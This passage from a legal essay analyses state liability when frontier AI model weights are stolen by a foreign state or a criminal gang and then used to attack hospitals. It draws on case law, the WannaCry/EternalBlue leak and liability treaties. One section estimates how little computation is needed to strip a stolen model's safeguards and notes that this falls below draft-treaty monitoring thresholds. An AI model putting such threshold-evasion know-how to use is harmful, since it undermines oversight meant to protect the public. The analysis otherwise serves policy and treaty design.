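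If the company had lost $200 million and a court attributed a quarter of that to its poor security (both figures are invented), A would recover $150 million. Many people would object to reducing what a thief owes because the victim had poor security. Article 39 lets a court take that objection into account, because the weight of any negligence depends on the circumstances as well as on how much it contributed to the damage. A court could reasonably make only a small deduction when the wrongdoer had deliberately exploited the weakness.

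Delay may also reduce the compensation A receives. In the *LaGrand* case, over the execution of two German brothers, Germany sued the United States at the last moment. The Court said that it would have taken the delay into account if Germany had asked for money. A government that kept a theft secret for two years to protect its sources could face the same criticism.

A would also have to be careful about what it said in each case. If a court had held A negligent in C's lawsuit, B would cite that judgment. If A had argued against C that nobody could have kept B's spies out, it could use the same argument against B to show that the company's lapses made no difference.

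### Can the thief complain that it was easy to steal?

If A and B have both joined a treaty on protecting model weights, B could steal a model from a company in A and then complain to the other parties that A failed to secure the weights.

A's first answer would come from the 1927 judgment in the *Chorzów Factory* case, which preceded the better-known ruling on reparation. Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory without following the procedure in its convention with Germany. When Germany sued, Poland objected that the owners should have gone to another tribunal first. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a party cannot rely on the other side's failure to fulfil an obligation, or to use a means of redress, if its own illegal act prevented the other side from doing so. Poland's objection failed because its conduct had kept the owners from that tribunal.

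The principle fits A's case only if B's theft was illegal, which it may not be under general international law. The theft probably breaches the treaty, because a party that has agreed to protect weights from theft can hardly perform the treaty in good faith while stealing them, even if the text doesn't mention its own spies. The negotiators would still be wise to forbid such theft expressly.

A must also show that B *prevented* it from doing its duty. If A had guaranteed that nobody would steal the weights, B's theft itself put A in breach, and A could rely directly on *Chorzów*. But if the treaty required each party to bring its companies up to security level 4 by a certain date, and A missed that date by a year, B did not prevent A from meeting it, because the company's defences were already inadequate before the theft.

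In that case, A would have to rely on the broader principle that a state may not benefit from its own wrong. The Commission accepts this principle but did not make it a separate defence in the Articles. It also noted that tribunals have rarely applied the related "clean hands" doctrine, under which a claimant's own misconduct bars its claim. A might therefore lose on the question of breach, but B would gain little. The theft did B no harm, so it could hardly expect more than a declaration of breach or a promise that A would improve its security. There is some case for allowing even that remedy, because the same weak security could next let in a criminal gang and put every party to the treaty at risk.

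To use either argument, A would also have to prove that B was the thief, and B would deny it. But C did nothing to prevent A from protecting the weights, so A can't use B's misconduct to answer C's complaint.

### Suing A when B is not in court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. B is unlikely to accept it here, so C may be able to sue only A. A would then argue that the Court cannot decide the case without judging B in its absence.

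They would rely on the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. During the Second World War, German forces removed gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome. Britain, France and the United States later held the gold and proposed to give it to Britain towards the unpaid *Corfu Channel* compensation that Albania owed, unless Italy or Albania brought a claim. Italy claimed the gold, arguing that Albania had wronged it by nationalising the bank, in which Italy held most of the shares. The Court refused to decide this claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had acted unlawfully, and Albania had not consented.

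The Court applied the same rule in the *East Timor* case of 1995. Portugal sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia, which was then occupying the territory. The judges held that they could not assess Australia's conduct without first ruling on whether Indonesia's was lawful, and Indonesia was not a party to the case.

Nauru had more success against Australia. Australia, New Zealand and Britain had been jointly responsible for governing the island, and Nauru sued Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining. Australia objected that a judgment against it would also condemn its two partners. In 1992, the Court rejected that objection by nine votes to four. A ruling might have implications for New Zealand and Britain, but the Court did not have to decide their responsibility before deciding Australia's.

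C's case looks more like Nauru's than Italy's if C argues that A neglected its own duty, that somebody copied the weights as a result, and that an attack using the copy closed the hospitals. The Court can find all of this without deciding whether B broke any rule. In *Corfu Channel*, similarly, Albania's responsibility rested on its own knowledge and silence, so the Court did not need to decide who had laid the mines or whether that state had acted unlawfully.

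The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *El-Masri* (2012), which Nollkaemper and colleagues discuss. Macedonian agents had handed a man over to the CIA, whose officers then mistreated him. The court ruled only on Macedonia's conduct, although the United States had plainly taken part.

The *Monetary Gold* rule could still bar C's claim against A, depending on what C argues. If C accused A of assisting B under Article 16, the Court would have to establish that B had committed a wrongful act, since Article 16 covers only assistance with such an act. The International Law Commission accepts that the rule may well apply to such claims. C would run a similar risk if it argued only that A had let B use A's territory to violate C's rights. C would be safer relying on A's failure to guard the weights or to warn other states.

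A would face the same obstacle if it lost and wanted B to contribute, because it couldn't sue B without B's consent. After the 1992 ruling, Australia settled with Nauru for the full amount of the claim, and New Zealand and Britain later agreed to contribute. The three governments were friendly and had run the island together, whereas B would probably still be denying that it had entered the company's network.

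## What changes if the thieves are criminals?

Suppose instead that a criminal gang based in A, with no government behind it, copies the weights. Months later it uses the model to lock the computers in C's hospitals and demands a ransom. C suffers the same loss as before, but A now has to explain why it failed to stop a gang that its own police could have arrested.

### Thieves the state can reach

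A can no longer object that due diligence doesn't cover another government's acts. Much of the law on due diligence developed to deal with private wrongdoers on a state's own territory, of which the gang is a typical example. A can search the gang's premises and freeze its money, and its members have no immunity in A's courts.

The theft is still not A's own act. *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2006) compares the rules on when a state is responsible for people's acts with vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. States are generally liable for people they control, such as their officials, which gives them a reason to use that control. A can police the gang but doesn't run it, so C can complain only that A failed to police it.

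If the gang launches its attack from A, C also has the ordinary *Corfu Channel* claim about the use of A's territory. But the gang could run the model on rented servers in another country, and C would then again have to argue that A owed it a duty to protect the weights.

The United States and Britain could keep denying that due diligence binds them online, but they have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which obliges its parties to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate it. The convention doesn't oblige them to make companies guard their networks, so it gives C more support for demanding that A act after the theft than for arguing that A should have prevented it.

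### What A should have been able to stop

If B's spies stole the weights, A could argue that even excellent security might have failed. That argument is much weaker if the thieves are criminals, because level 3 security should stop a criminal gang. A could hardly call that level unattainable, since the leading American companies had come close to it by late 2026. If A required no security measures, C should find a breach easier to prove than it would after a theft by spies.

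A criminal theft can also leave A in a stronger legal position than a theft by B. A government that enforces level 3 and plans nothing further may have failed in its duty if B steals the weights, but it has probably done enough if a gang gets past the same security through unusual luck. Whether a criminal theft is worse for A therefore depends on how much protection A had required.

C may also say that A's police had been warned. The General Claims Commission, which the United States and Mexico had set up to settle their citizens' claims, looked closely at a warning in *George Adams Kennedy (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1927). Kennedy was an assistant manager at a mine in Sonora. In November 1919, after the company had dismissed three workers who were calling for a strike, one of them shot him in the leg and crippled him for life.

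The company had written to the mayor the day before about threats and "difficulties" with its workers. The commissioners found this too vague to require urgent measures. Kennedy said that the company had later sent someone to ask for a policeman at the mine at half past six the next morning, when the trouble started. That request was specific enough, but nobody could prove that the mayor had received it, and the commissioners rejected the claim for failure to protect Kennedy. C would therefore want a record showing that A's police received its warning and that the warning named the gang or the company.

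### "With even stronger reason"

The gang chooses to steal as freely as B does, but that choice should not break the chain of causation if A had a duty to guard against such thefts. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator who left a door unlocked had to pay for what an ordinary burglar took.

In its commentary on Article 31, the International Law Commission cites *Corfu Channel* for the view that a concurrent cause doesn't reduce reparation. It says the same result should follow *a fortiori* (with even stronger reason) when the other cause is a private person's act or a natural event such as a flood. Its explanation is a short remark in brackets that another state "might be held separately responsible". If an injured state can recover everything from one state even when it could also claim against another, it should surely be able to do so when it has no other state to claim against.

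That is a good argument about C's need for compensation, but it does little to establish what is fair to A. When two states are responsible, the one that pays in full may be able to recover a share from the other. When the thieves are a gang, A can recover a share only if it can find the gang's money. Full liability is therefore harsher on A when the thieves are criminals, which the Commission treats as the easier case. A could accept the rule for two states and still deny that it extends to criminals.

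The premise of the *a fortiori* argument is also less secure than the term implies. The Court in *Corfu Channel* never found out who laid the mines, so the case does not clearly show a state paying in full even though another state was also to blame. The flood is also an odd comparison, because nobody can prosecute or sue a flood, and no one else is at fault when a state neglects its dams.

C has a better reason to demand full reparation. If A's duty was meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals, a crime committed with a stolen model is the harm A should have prevented. A is also, if anything, more to blame, because police and regulators can do more about a gang in their own city than about a foreign intelligence service. The Commission's result is probably right, but because of the duty's purpose, not because C has no other state to sue.

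### Seven thefts in eight

C would also find it easier to show that A's neglect made a difference. Suppose a gang had a 40% chance of stealing the weights with the company's actual security, and would have had a 5% chance with the security that A should have required. These figures are invented. In 100 such attempts, the gang would succeed 40 times instead of 5, so A's failure accounts for 35 of the 40 thefts:

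(40 − 5) ÷ 40 = 7/8, or 87.5%

The equivalent figure for B's spies was one sixth. If the loss were $100 million, C would recover all of it under an all-or-nothing test and $87.5 million under a lost-chance approach.

C must still show that the gang needed the stolen model. If there was a 20% chance that the gang would have closed the hospitals anyway, perhaps with an open-weight model, A's failure would account for 80% of seven eighths, or 70%, of the risk. C would still meet a more-likely-than-not standard. On the same assumption, the one-sixth figure for B's spies would fall to about 13%.

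A gang may also find the stolen model harder to use. A frontier model needs a lot of computing power, which an intelligence service may own but a gang would probably have to rent or steal. A might argue that this made an attack unlikely. C could answer that it also gave A another opportunity to act, since A could have asked cloud companies to look for a customer running the stolen model.

### No second state to share the bill

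If A pays C in full, it may have nobody to ask for a contribution. Article 47 concerns cases where several states are responsible. The broader principles that Nollkaemper and colleagues propose would not help either, because they limit shared responsibility to "international persons", defined as states and international organisations. That definition excludes a gang, however much of the harm it caused.

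A can use its own law instead. It can confiscate the gang's cryptocurrency, order convicted members to pay compensation, and fine the company or require it to insure against future thefts. None of this reduces what A owes C in the meantime. If A pays C $100 million and recovers only $3 million from the gang, A's taxpayers bear the other $97 million unless the company or its insurers pay some of it.

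If criminals stole the weights, the International Court of Justice could decide C's claim against A without judging the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case, so the *Monetary Gold* rule would not block the claim. A must still have accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

The two governments might prefer to settle without deciding whether A owed anything. After a riot against Greek residents of South Omaha in 1909, the United States paid Greece $40,000 for injuries and destroyed property as an "act of grace", without admitting legal liability. A could do the same if it doubts the duty exists but wants to stay on good terms with C.

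### Catching the thieves afterwards

Once the crime has happened, A also has a duty to look for the criminals and punish them. The best-known authority is the General Claims Commission's *United States on behalf of Laura M. B. Janes et al* (1927), an opinion dated 16 November 1926. Byron Janes was an American mine superintendent in Sonora. In July 1918 a dismissed employee, Pedro Carbajal, shot him dead in front of witnesses. The police were slow to pursue Carbajal, and Mexico never punished him.

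The United States claimed $25,000 for the widow and children. The commissioners held that Carbajal was responsible for killing Janes, and Mexico only for failing to pursue him properly. They rejected an older theory that would have made Mexico pay for the killing itself, on the ground that a state which leaves a murderer unpunished has in effect approved of the murder. They awarded $12,000 for the harm caused by Mexico's failure, including the family's distress at the neglect and the loss of their chance to sue the murderer.

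It is hard to put a monetary value on this kind of harm. The *Lusitania* claims of 1923 concerned a British liner that a German submarine had sunk. Arangio-Ruiz recalls that the umpire in those claims considered grief and humiliation real injuries, and said a victim should not go without compensation merely because nobody can measure such injuries exactly. If A let the gang go unpunished, C could ask for money on behalf of the families of patients who had died, and for an apology for the affront to C as a state.

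A nominal punishment would not satisfy the duty. The man who shot Kennedy received two months in prison, and the commissioners called such a disproportionate penalty "half punishment or no punishment at all". They awarded Kennedy $6,000 of the $50,000 the United States had claimed. But an unsuccessful investigation is not necessarily a breach. In *L. F. H. Neer and Pauline Neer (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), decided a month before *Janes*, the same body rejected a claim over an American's unpunished murder. It held that the authorities' conduct had to amount to an outrage, or fall so far below international standards that every reasonable person would recognise it as inadequate.

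All three claims concerned Americans who were attacked in Mexico, but C's patients were never in A. C would have to argue that the duty extends to victims abroad, or rely on a treaty. The Convention on Cybercrime would help if A refused to extradite a gang member because he was its citizen. At C's request, A would then have to pass the case to its own prosecutors.

How much A owes depends heavily on when it failed to act. If A's police do nothing after the hospitals have closed, *Janes* suggests that A owes compensation only for the effects of letting the gang go. But suppose the police knew in March who had stolen the weights, did nothing, and the gang attacked in June. An arrest in March might have prevented the attack. C could then claim for the hospital closures themselves, because by failing to pursue the theft, A also failed to prevent the attack.

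### Loss that several criminals caused

Several gangs might attack the hospitals at once, some with the stolen model and some with ordinary tools, and leave no evidence of who did what. C would cite the *Zafiro* award of 1925 (reprinted in the United Nations' collection of arbitral decisions), which required the United States to pay for losses that unknown looters had partly caused.

On 4 May 1898, three days after the battle of Manila Bay, the American supply ship *Zafiro* moored at Cavité to take on coal. The naval officer and the captain went to look at the Spanish gun batteries. The officers had already seen people plundering the town when the first mate let half the crew go ashore unsupervised. Crew members then robbed the homes of the three claimants, who worked for the Manila Slipway Company and lived in its houses. Insurgents and probably some of the company's other workers took other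 things.

The tribunal awarded the claimants 6,156.50 Mexican dollars in all but refused interest, which was an important concession to the United States. At an assumed simple rate of 5% a year, interest over 27 years would have more than doubled the award. The United States was formally liable for the whole loss, but it may have paid less than half of it in real terms.

A would also point out that the *Zafiro* was under American naval command and that the tribunal blamed the officers for failing to control their own crew. A did not employ the gang. The same tribunal was more lenient about merely failing to prevent other people's crimes. It rejected British claims over a Philippine town that insurgents had burned while American forces were capturing it. The claimants said a different landing plan might have prevented the fires, but the arbitrators declined to second-guess experienced officers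 in difficult circumstances. *Zafiro*'s rule about proof therefore helps C only if C first shows that A's failure contributed substantially to the loss.

### Gangs that work for a government

Some gangs work for governments. Under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a gang's conduct counts as a state's own if the gang was acting on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. Paying a gang or letting it operate is not enough. The commentary reproduced in *International Law Commission Report*, on the website of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of the contras, the rebels whom the United States supported in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The United States was responsible for its own support, but the International Court of Justice could have treated the rebels' acts as American ones only in certain instances.

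Mikanagi explains why it is hard to prove that a state directed or controlled hackers. The International Court of Justice requires instructions or "effective control" over the specific operation, and in 2007 it rejected the looser test of overall control that the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had used. Computer evidence rarely meets the Court's standard. In 2018 an FBI agent submitted a 172-page affidavit about Park Jin Hyok, whom the United States accused of taking part in a series of attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The agent described shared email accounts, similar code and North Korean internet addresses. Mikanagi thinks this evidence, if accepted, would largely identify the equipment and people behind the attacks, but that concealment still made it difficult to prove the government's connection to each operation.

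He suggests that courts should accept circumstantial evidence and require less certainty to find a violation of sovereignty than to find genocide. That seems sensible, because a government that uses a gang to hide its role also controls much of the evidence. C can still sue A for A's own failures without proving who gave the gang its orders.

If C proves that B directed the gang, B becomes responsible too and A can seek a contribution from it. The effect on A's breach depends on what B supplied. If B only chose the target and paid for the theft, the gang was no more skilful than before, and level 3 security should still have stopped it. If B supplied secret software flaws and a team of specialists, a court should judge A's efforts as it would after a theft by B's own officers.

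Article 11 covers a government that later acknowledges a private act and adopts it as its own. B's president might praise the gang on television, declare the theft a national operation and put the gang's leaders on the state payroll. That could make the theft B's act even if B had not known about it beforehand. It would not change what A should have done, because the people who broke in were still ordinary criminals.

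The gang might instead sell the weights to B's intelligence service without announcing anything. B answers for the purchase and for any attack it carries out, but buying stolen weights doesn't by itself adopt the theft. Although A failed to stop a weak thief and thereby armed a strong state, B's strength may give A back its best excuse, because B might have stolen the weights itself if proper security had stopped the gang. Suppose B had an even chance of succeeding. It would then have got the weights anyway in half of the 35 thefts in 40 that better security would have stopped. A's failure therefore accounts for 17.5 out of 40, or 7/16, and C would lose under an all-or-nothing test.

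### A gang in another country, or a thief nobody finds

If the gang operates from State E, A can't arrest its members and again has power only over the company. But being abroad doesn't make the gang more skilful, so A should still have required security that would stop it. C may also have a claim against E, and probably a better one if E knew that the gang was attacking hospitals from its territory and did nothing. That claim fits the ordinary *Corfu Channel* rule and, as Mikanagi points out, doesn't require C to prove that E was behind the gang. If E were also liable, A and E could share the cost of compensating C.

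If the thief is unidentified, C can still prove that A had no security rules, but it can't easily show what better rules would have achieved. Investigators may be able to judge the thief's skill from the break-in. A break-in that used a password an employee had reused on a public website suggests that almost anyone could have got in, while one that combined four previously unknown software flaws suggests a state.

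If the evidence suggests neither, a court might have to average the possibilities. Suppose that, on the evidence, the thief was equally likely to be B or a gang, and that A's failure accounts for one sixth of thefts by B and seven eighths of thefts by gangs. The average is 25/48, or about 52%. The table compares the results for a loss of $100 million, assuming the hospitals' attackers needed the stolen model.

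| Who took the weights | Share due to A's failure | All-or-nothing award | Lost-chance award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang that used them itself | 7/8 | $100 million | $87.5 million |
| A gang that sold them to B | 7/16 | Nothing | $43.8 million |
| Nobody knows: B or a gang | 25/48 | $100 million | $52.1 million |

In the last row, a slightly greater chance that B was the thief would reduce an all-or-nothing award from $100 million to zero. The governments would therefore have unusual reasons to blame different people. A would want to show that a foreign intelligence service had robbed it, while C would do better in court by arguing that the thieves were ordinary criminals, even if it were hostile to B.

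### Why the weaker thief may cost A more

A government that has neglected security altogether is therefore more exposed to liability when criminals steal the weights than when spies do. C can establish the duty and the breach more easily and has a stronger case on causation, and A will probably have to pay alone. If A had enforced level 3, it might well owe nothing for the gang's theft.

The best objection to this result is that the strongest thieves are likely to do the most damage. Suppose a gang's attack would cost C $100 million and an attack by B would cost $2 billion. On the earlier figures, A's failure accounts for $87.5 million of the expected loss after a theft by the gang and about $333 million after a theft by B. But under an all-or-nothing test, A would pay $100 million for the gang's attack and nothing for B's. A finance minister who cared only about compensation would therefore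 fund only enough security to stop criminals.

A can reply that it makes sense to hold governments liable where they have the most control, reasoning that Posner and Sykes also describe. Criminals are more numerous than first-rate intelligence services, and keeping them out closes one route by which B might obtain the weights. These points justify requiring level 3 first, but not giving A less reason to improve security as the likely damage grows.

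Most of the imbalance comes from the all-or-nothing test. Under a lost-chance approach, A would owe its share after either attack, so neglecting the larger danger would cost A more. Until courts or governments adopt a similar approach, C's strongest claim for compensation will often be for the smaller of its two losses.

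## How do treaties and practice treat the theft of other dangerous things?

Something close to C's case happened in 2017, but it involved a stolen hacking tool rather than a model, and the state that lost control of it was the United States.

### The tool behind WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software and built a program, EternalBlue, that used it to take over computers remotely. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained this and other NSA tools, though nobody has publicly established how, and began publishing them in the summer of 2016. According to CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, the group released another bundle, which included EternalBlue, on 14 April 2017.

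WannaCry followed on 12 May. This ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between computers, and Fortune (2017) reported that it locked more than 200,000 of them. It disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. In late June NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program into companies around the world. It used two leaked NSA tools, EternalBlue and one other, along with passwords taken from infected machines. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and several allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, and both governments denied it.

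The United States was therefore roughly in A's position, and Britain in C's. A claim against the United States would have been simpler in one respect. The NSA is a state organ, so its failure to guard the tool was the state's own conduct, and the claim would not have depended on how well the government had regulated a private company.

Many people did blame the United States. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", as Arizona Public Radio (2017) reported. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, pointed to the American intelligence services, and the state-run *China Daily* wrote that the NSA should bear some of the blame. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, replied that the NSA had not built a tool for holding data to ransom and that the people who had built one were the culprits. His argument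 is much the same as A's claim that B's free choice broke the chain of causation.

However, no government appears to have made a legal claim against the United States. A could treat this silence as evidence that states don't think a government has to pay for what others do with a weapon it failed to guard. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law allow such an inference only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

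Those conditions were probably not met. The United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since 1986, so the victims had no obvious court in which to bring a claim. The American government had not publicly acknowledged that the tool was its own. Britain works closely with the NSA, and British hospitals had not installed a software update released two months earlier. Russia and China had hacking tools of their own and little reason to create a rule against losing them. Governments therefore had reasons to stay quiet whatever they thought the law was.

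The silence still counts against C, because C needs evidence that states already accept a duty to guard dangerous software. The largest recorded loss of such software, which was followed by billions of dollars of damage, would have been a natural time to invoke that duty. The silence doesn't prove that no such duty exists, but C lacks a precedent it badly needs.

### A warning that worked, and a copy that nobody noticed

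The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw once it knew it had lost the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry, and computers that had installed it were safe from EternalBlue. A state that loses model weights can't protect others with a single patch, because a model doesn't depend on one flaw. But the company still has its own copy of the model. It could use that copy to search widely used software for the flaws that the thief is likely to find, and report them to the makers. If C can establish a duty to warn, this testing and reporting is probably the most useful thing it could demand.

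The Shadow Brokers may not have been the only outsiders with NSA tools. Symantec's *Buckeye* (May 2019) describes a hacking group that used variants of those tools at least a year before the 2017 leak. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) dates the first use to March 2016. CBS News noted that Symantec itself does not name countries. A Symantec security director said the company had never seen such a case before.

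Symantec thought it most likely that the NSA had used the tools against the group's computers, and that the group had captured the code and rebuilt it. According to The Hacker News (2019), Symantec considered a poorly secured server or a disloyal insider less likely.

If Symantec is right, Buckeye learned from an attack, so the NSA's storage need not have failed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers avoids this problem, but A's armed forces might not if they loaded the weights onto equipment an enemy could capture. C would then have to show which copy B had used. The Buckeye case also suggests that a state shouldn't assume nobody has its tools just because none have leaked publicly.

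### Treaties that tell states to guard things

The closest treaty duty concerns nuclear material. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with international transport. An amendment in force since 2016 also requires each party to maintain a regime for protecting nuclear material and facilities at home. Under Article 2A, the regime's aims include protecting against theft and rapidly recovering stolen material.

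This is an obligation of conduct. Parties must have laws, a competent authority and an "appropriate" regime, and must apply a list of fundamental principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One principle is that states should base protection on their current evaluation of the threat. In practice, many governments specify the attackers a nuclear site must be able to resist, known as the design basis threat, and keep responsibility for dealing with anything stronger.

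A similar division would suit model weights. Companies would have to reach level 3 or 4, and A would deal with stronger attackers.

Article 5 of the convention also requires a party, after a theft, to take appropriate steps to inform other states as soon as possible if they appear to be concerned. C would have wanted this kind of notice from A.

The convention fits theft by a foreign state less well. Article 2 excludes the official activities of a state's military forces, so far as other rules of international law govern those activities. If B's military intelligence service stole plutonium, B could argue that the convention did not govern the theft. A would still have to maintain a protection regime. The convention also exempts material held for military purposes and has no rule about compensating a state later harmed with stolen material.

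The UN Security Council imposed a related duty in 2004. Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep them from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Council could do the same for dangerous model weights without waiting for states to sign a treaty. However, the United States, Britain and China could each veto such a resolution, and all three have AI companies whose interests they may want to protect.

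The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 would help C less. Under Article 11, parties involved in a transfer of conventional arms must take measures to prevent their diversion, and an exporting state must assess the risk beforehand. A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, which *may* include alerting states that could be affected. These duties apply to transfers, so they don't clearly cover a rifle stolen from the depot where it has always been. The treaty's list of weapons runs from battle tanks to small arms and does not include software.

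A rule modelled on Article 11 would therefore not cover the basic example, in which the company never sends its weights abroad. It would apply if the company placed a copy in an ally's data centre and B stole that copy. The rule would have required A to check the ally's security before allowing the transfer.

### Treaties that decide who pays

Other treaties deal with compensation, and liability under them usually depends little on how well anyone guarded the dangerous thing. Under the *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963), the operator of a nuclear installation is liable without proof of fault. The operator remains liable for material that came from the installation until another operator takes it over, so theft does not end its liability, because a thief is not an operator.

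The convention's time limits confirm that the operator's liability covers stolen material. A victim normally has ten years from the nuclear incident to sue. If the material was stolen, the ten years still run from the incident, but no claim is possible more than twenty years after the theft. The operator can therefore be liable for years after losing control of the material.

In return, the operator gets several protections. The state where the installation stands may cap its liability, originally at as little as $5 million per incident. The operator is not liable for an incident caused directly by armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. It can also recover its payments from an individual who caused the incident intentionally. Article XVIII preserves whatever rights states have under general international law, so a victim's claim against the operator doesn't end a claim by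 the victim's government against the operator's state.

Under such a rule, C's hospitals in the example could sue the company in A without having to prove that better security would have stopped B. A twenty-year limit would be far too long, though, because open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in less than a year. A limit of two or three years after the theft would probably cover most of the period in which the stolen copy gave B an advantage.

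Oil pollution law is more lenient toward the owner. Under the 1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, a tanker's owner is liable even without fault unless it proves that the damage was "wholly caused" by a third party acting with intent to cause damage. The owner of a well-guarded tanker would normally not be liable if a saboteur blew it up.

An AI company would want the same exception but might not meet two of its terms. The exception requires that B *wholly* caused the damage, which B did not do if the company's carelessness helped it get in. The exception also requires an intention to cause damage. B's officers may not have had that intention when they copied the weights, though B's government had it when it attacked the hospitals. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to say whether the intention must accompany the copying or the attack.

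If the owner of a sabotaged tanker has a defence, a separate fund can compensate the victims. The fund is financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. It has its own exception for acts of war, but not for ordinary sabotage. This allows a treaty to excuse an innocent owner without leaving equally innocent victims, such as a fishing village, to bear the loss.

Space law is the harshest on the home state. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground. A state counts as a launching state even if somebody else launches the object from its territory, and states that launch together are jointly liable for the whole loss. Liability can be reduced if the claimant was grossly negligent or intended the damage, but the convention has no similar exception for the acts of a third party, so the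 launching state would still have to pay if hackers crashed its satellite into a hospital.

Canada invoked the convention after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over its territory in 1978. It claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union settled for C$3 million in 1981, which shows that states can still negotiate the amount under strict liability.

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies. A similar clause for frontier AI would make the company's carelessness count as A's own, reversing one of the basic results in C's case.

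The table applies the main rule of each regime to a theft by B followed by an attack on C.

| Rule borrowed | Who would pay C, apart from B? | Would good security help them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection convention | A, if ordinary state responsibility requires it | Yes, A would have done its duty |
| Nuclear liability convention | The company, up to a cap | No |
| Oil pollution convention | The company, unless B wholly caused the damage | Yes, it would support the exception |
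| Space Liability Convention | A, for the whole loss | No |

C might argue that these treaties reflect a general principle that states must control exceptionally dangerous things. The treaties do show that such duties are workable and that governments will accept them even when a thief is the likely cause of harm. But A can reply that governments negotiated separate rules for each danger because no general rule was adequate, and that these rules differ too much to be evidence of a common one. A's reply describes existing law better, but C's examples would be valuable in negotiations.

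The analogy with nuclear material also has a practical limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because people can distribute them instantly, and that governments should concentrate on hardware. This is right about weights that are already public, but weights that a company still keeps secret are worth guarding because nobody can recall them once they are stolen.

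### What the draft AI agreements leave out

Several researchers have proposed international agreements on AI. Most of these proposals aim to stop companies from training more dangerous models, so the theft of existing ones gets little attention.

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10^22, and house large groups of AI chips in declared facilities open to inspection.

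No article obliges a party to protect its companies' weights from theft. A list of measures that governments could take today includes better security against terrorists and rogue states, but the list is not part of the agreement. The coalition's technical body would have to maintain "robust security practices", which matters because it could request copies of models from monitored training runs, giving B another place to steal from.

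Stealing a model would not clearly breach the draft either. Parties may not conduct further training above 10^23 operations on older models, but removing a stolen model's safeguards takes much less. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per weight for each token. For a model with a trillion weights and ten million tokens of harmful examples (an invented but generous figure), that gives:

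6 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^19 operations

This is less than a hundredth of the monitoring threshold. B could then run the altered model in a declared facility, where inspectors would mainly look for forbidden *training*.

The draft even gives B a possible excuse for breaking in. Each party may verify the others' compliance by "national technical means", which the draft defines to include cyber capabilities, and the others must not interfere. B could say that its officers entered the company's network to check for an illegal training run. A would answer that checking doesn't require copying the model, and that verification must respect international law. A's answer would be stronger if the draft said so.

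The draft's remedies are aimed at future compliance. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could require more monitoring, make a party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. It could not award C compensation. Because the council acts only by consensus, A or B could block a decision against itself if it had a seat. These gaps are understandable in a text written to prevent human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, also states that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

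A breach by B would be easier to show under an earlier draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have each party prohibit the development, possession and use of models above 10^24 operations. If B stole such a model, keeping it would be inconsistent with that promise, although the company in A should not have had it either. For less powerful models, the draft mentions information security only as an example of the regulations that a party might impose. Parties would also prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by withdrawing access through the developer's service, but withdrawing access would not affect a copy on B's machines.

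In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) pays more attention to security. He suggests that national rules become stricter as models improve, and that companies may need help from their own intelligence agencies to reach security levels 4 and 5. An international agency would check each country's regime, and countries that failed could no longer import advanced chips. That threat is serious for most governments but weaker for a home state that designs the chips itself.

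Technical papers on verification call for protecting weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends securing them and verifying that security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in a few places, under security that another party can check, and warns that protection against the best state attackers could take many years to achieve.

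Letting a rival's inspectors study the defences might also teach that rival how to get past them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes one possible solution, which is to hold the weights in special hardware that provides a basis for verifiable promises about access to them. Using neutral inspectors would be another.

Compensation is almost entirely absent from this literature. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that the responses to a breach in existing work are sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council, or allowing the parties to switch off each other's hardware. Governments also do not seem close to agreeing on anything stronger. The White House accord on superintelligence of 29 September 2026 provides for safety controls and outside audits, but Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, points out that it is not legally binding.

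### Choices for a treaty on stolen weights

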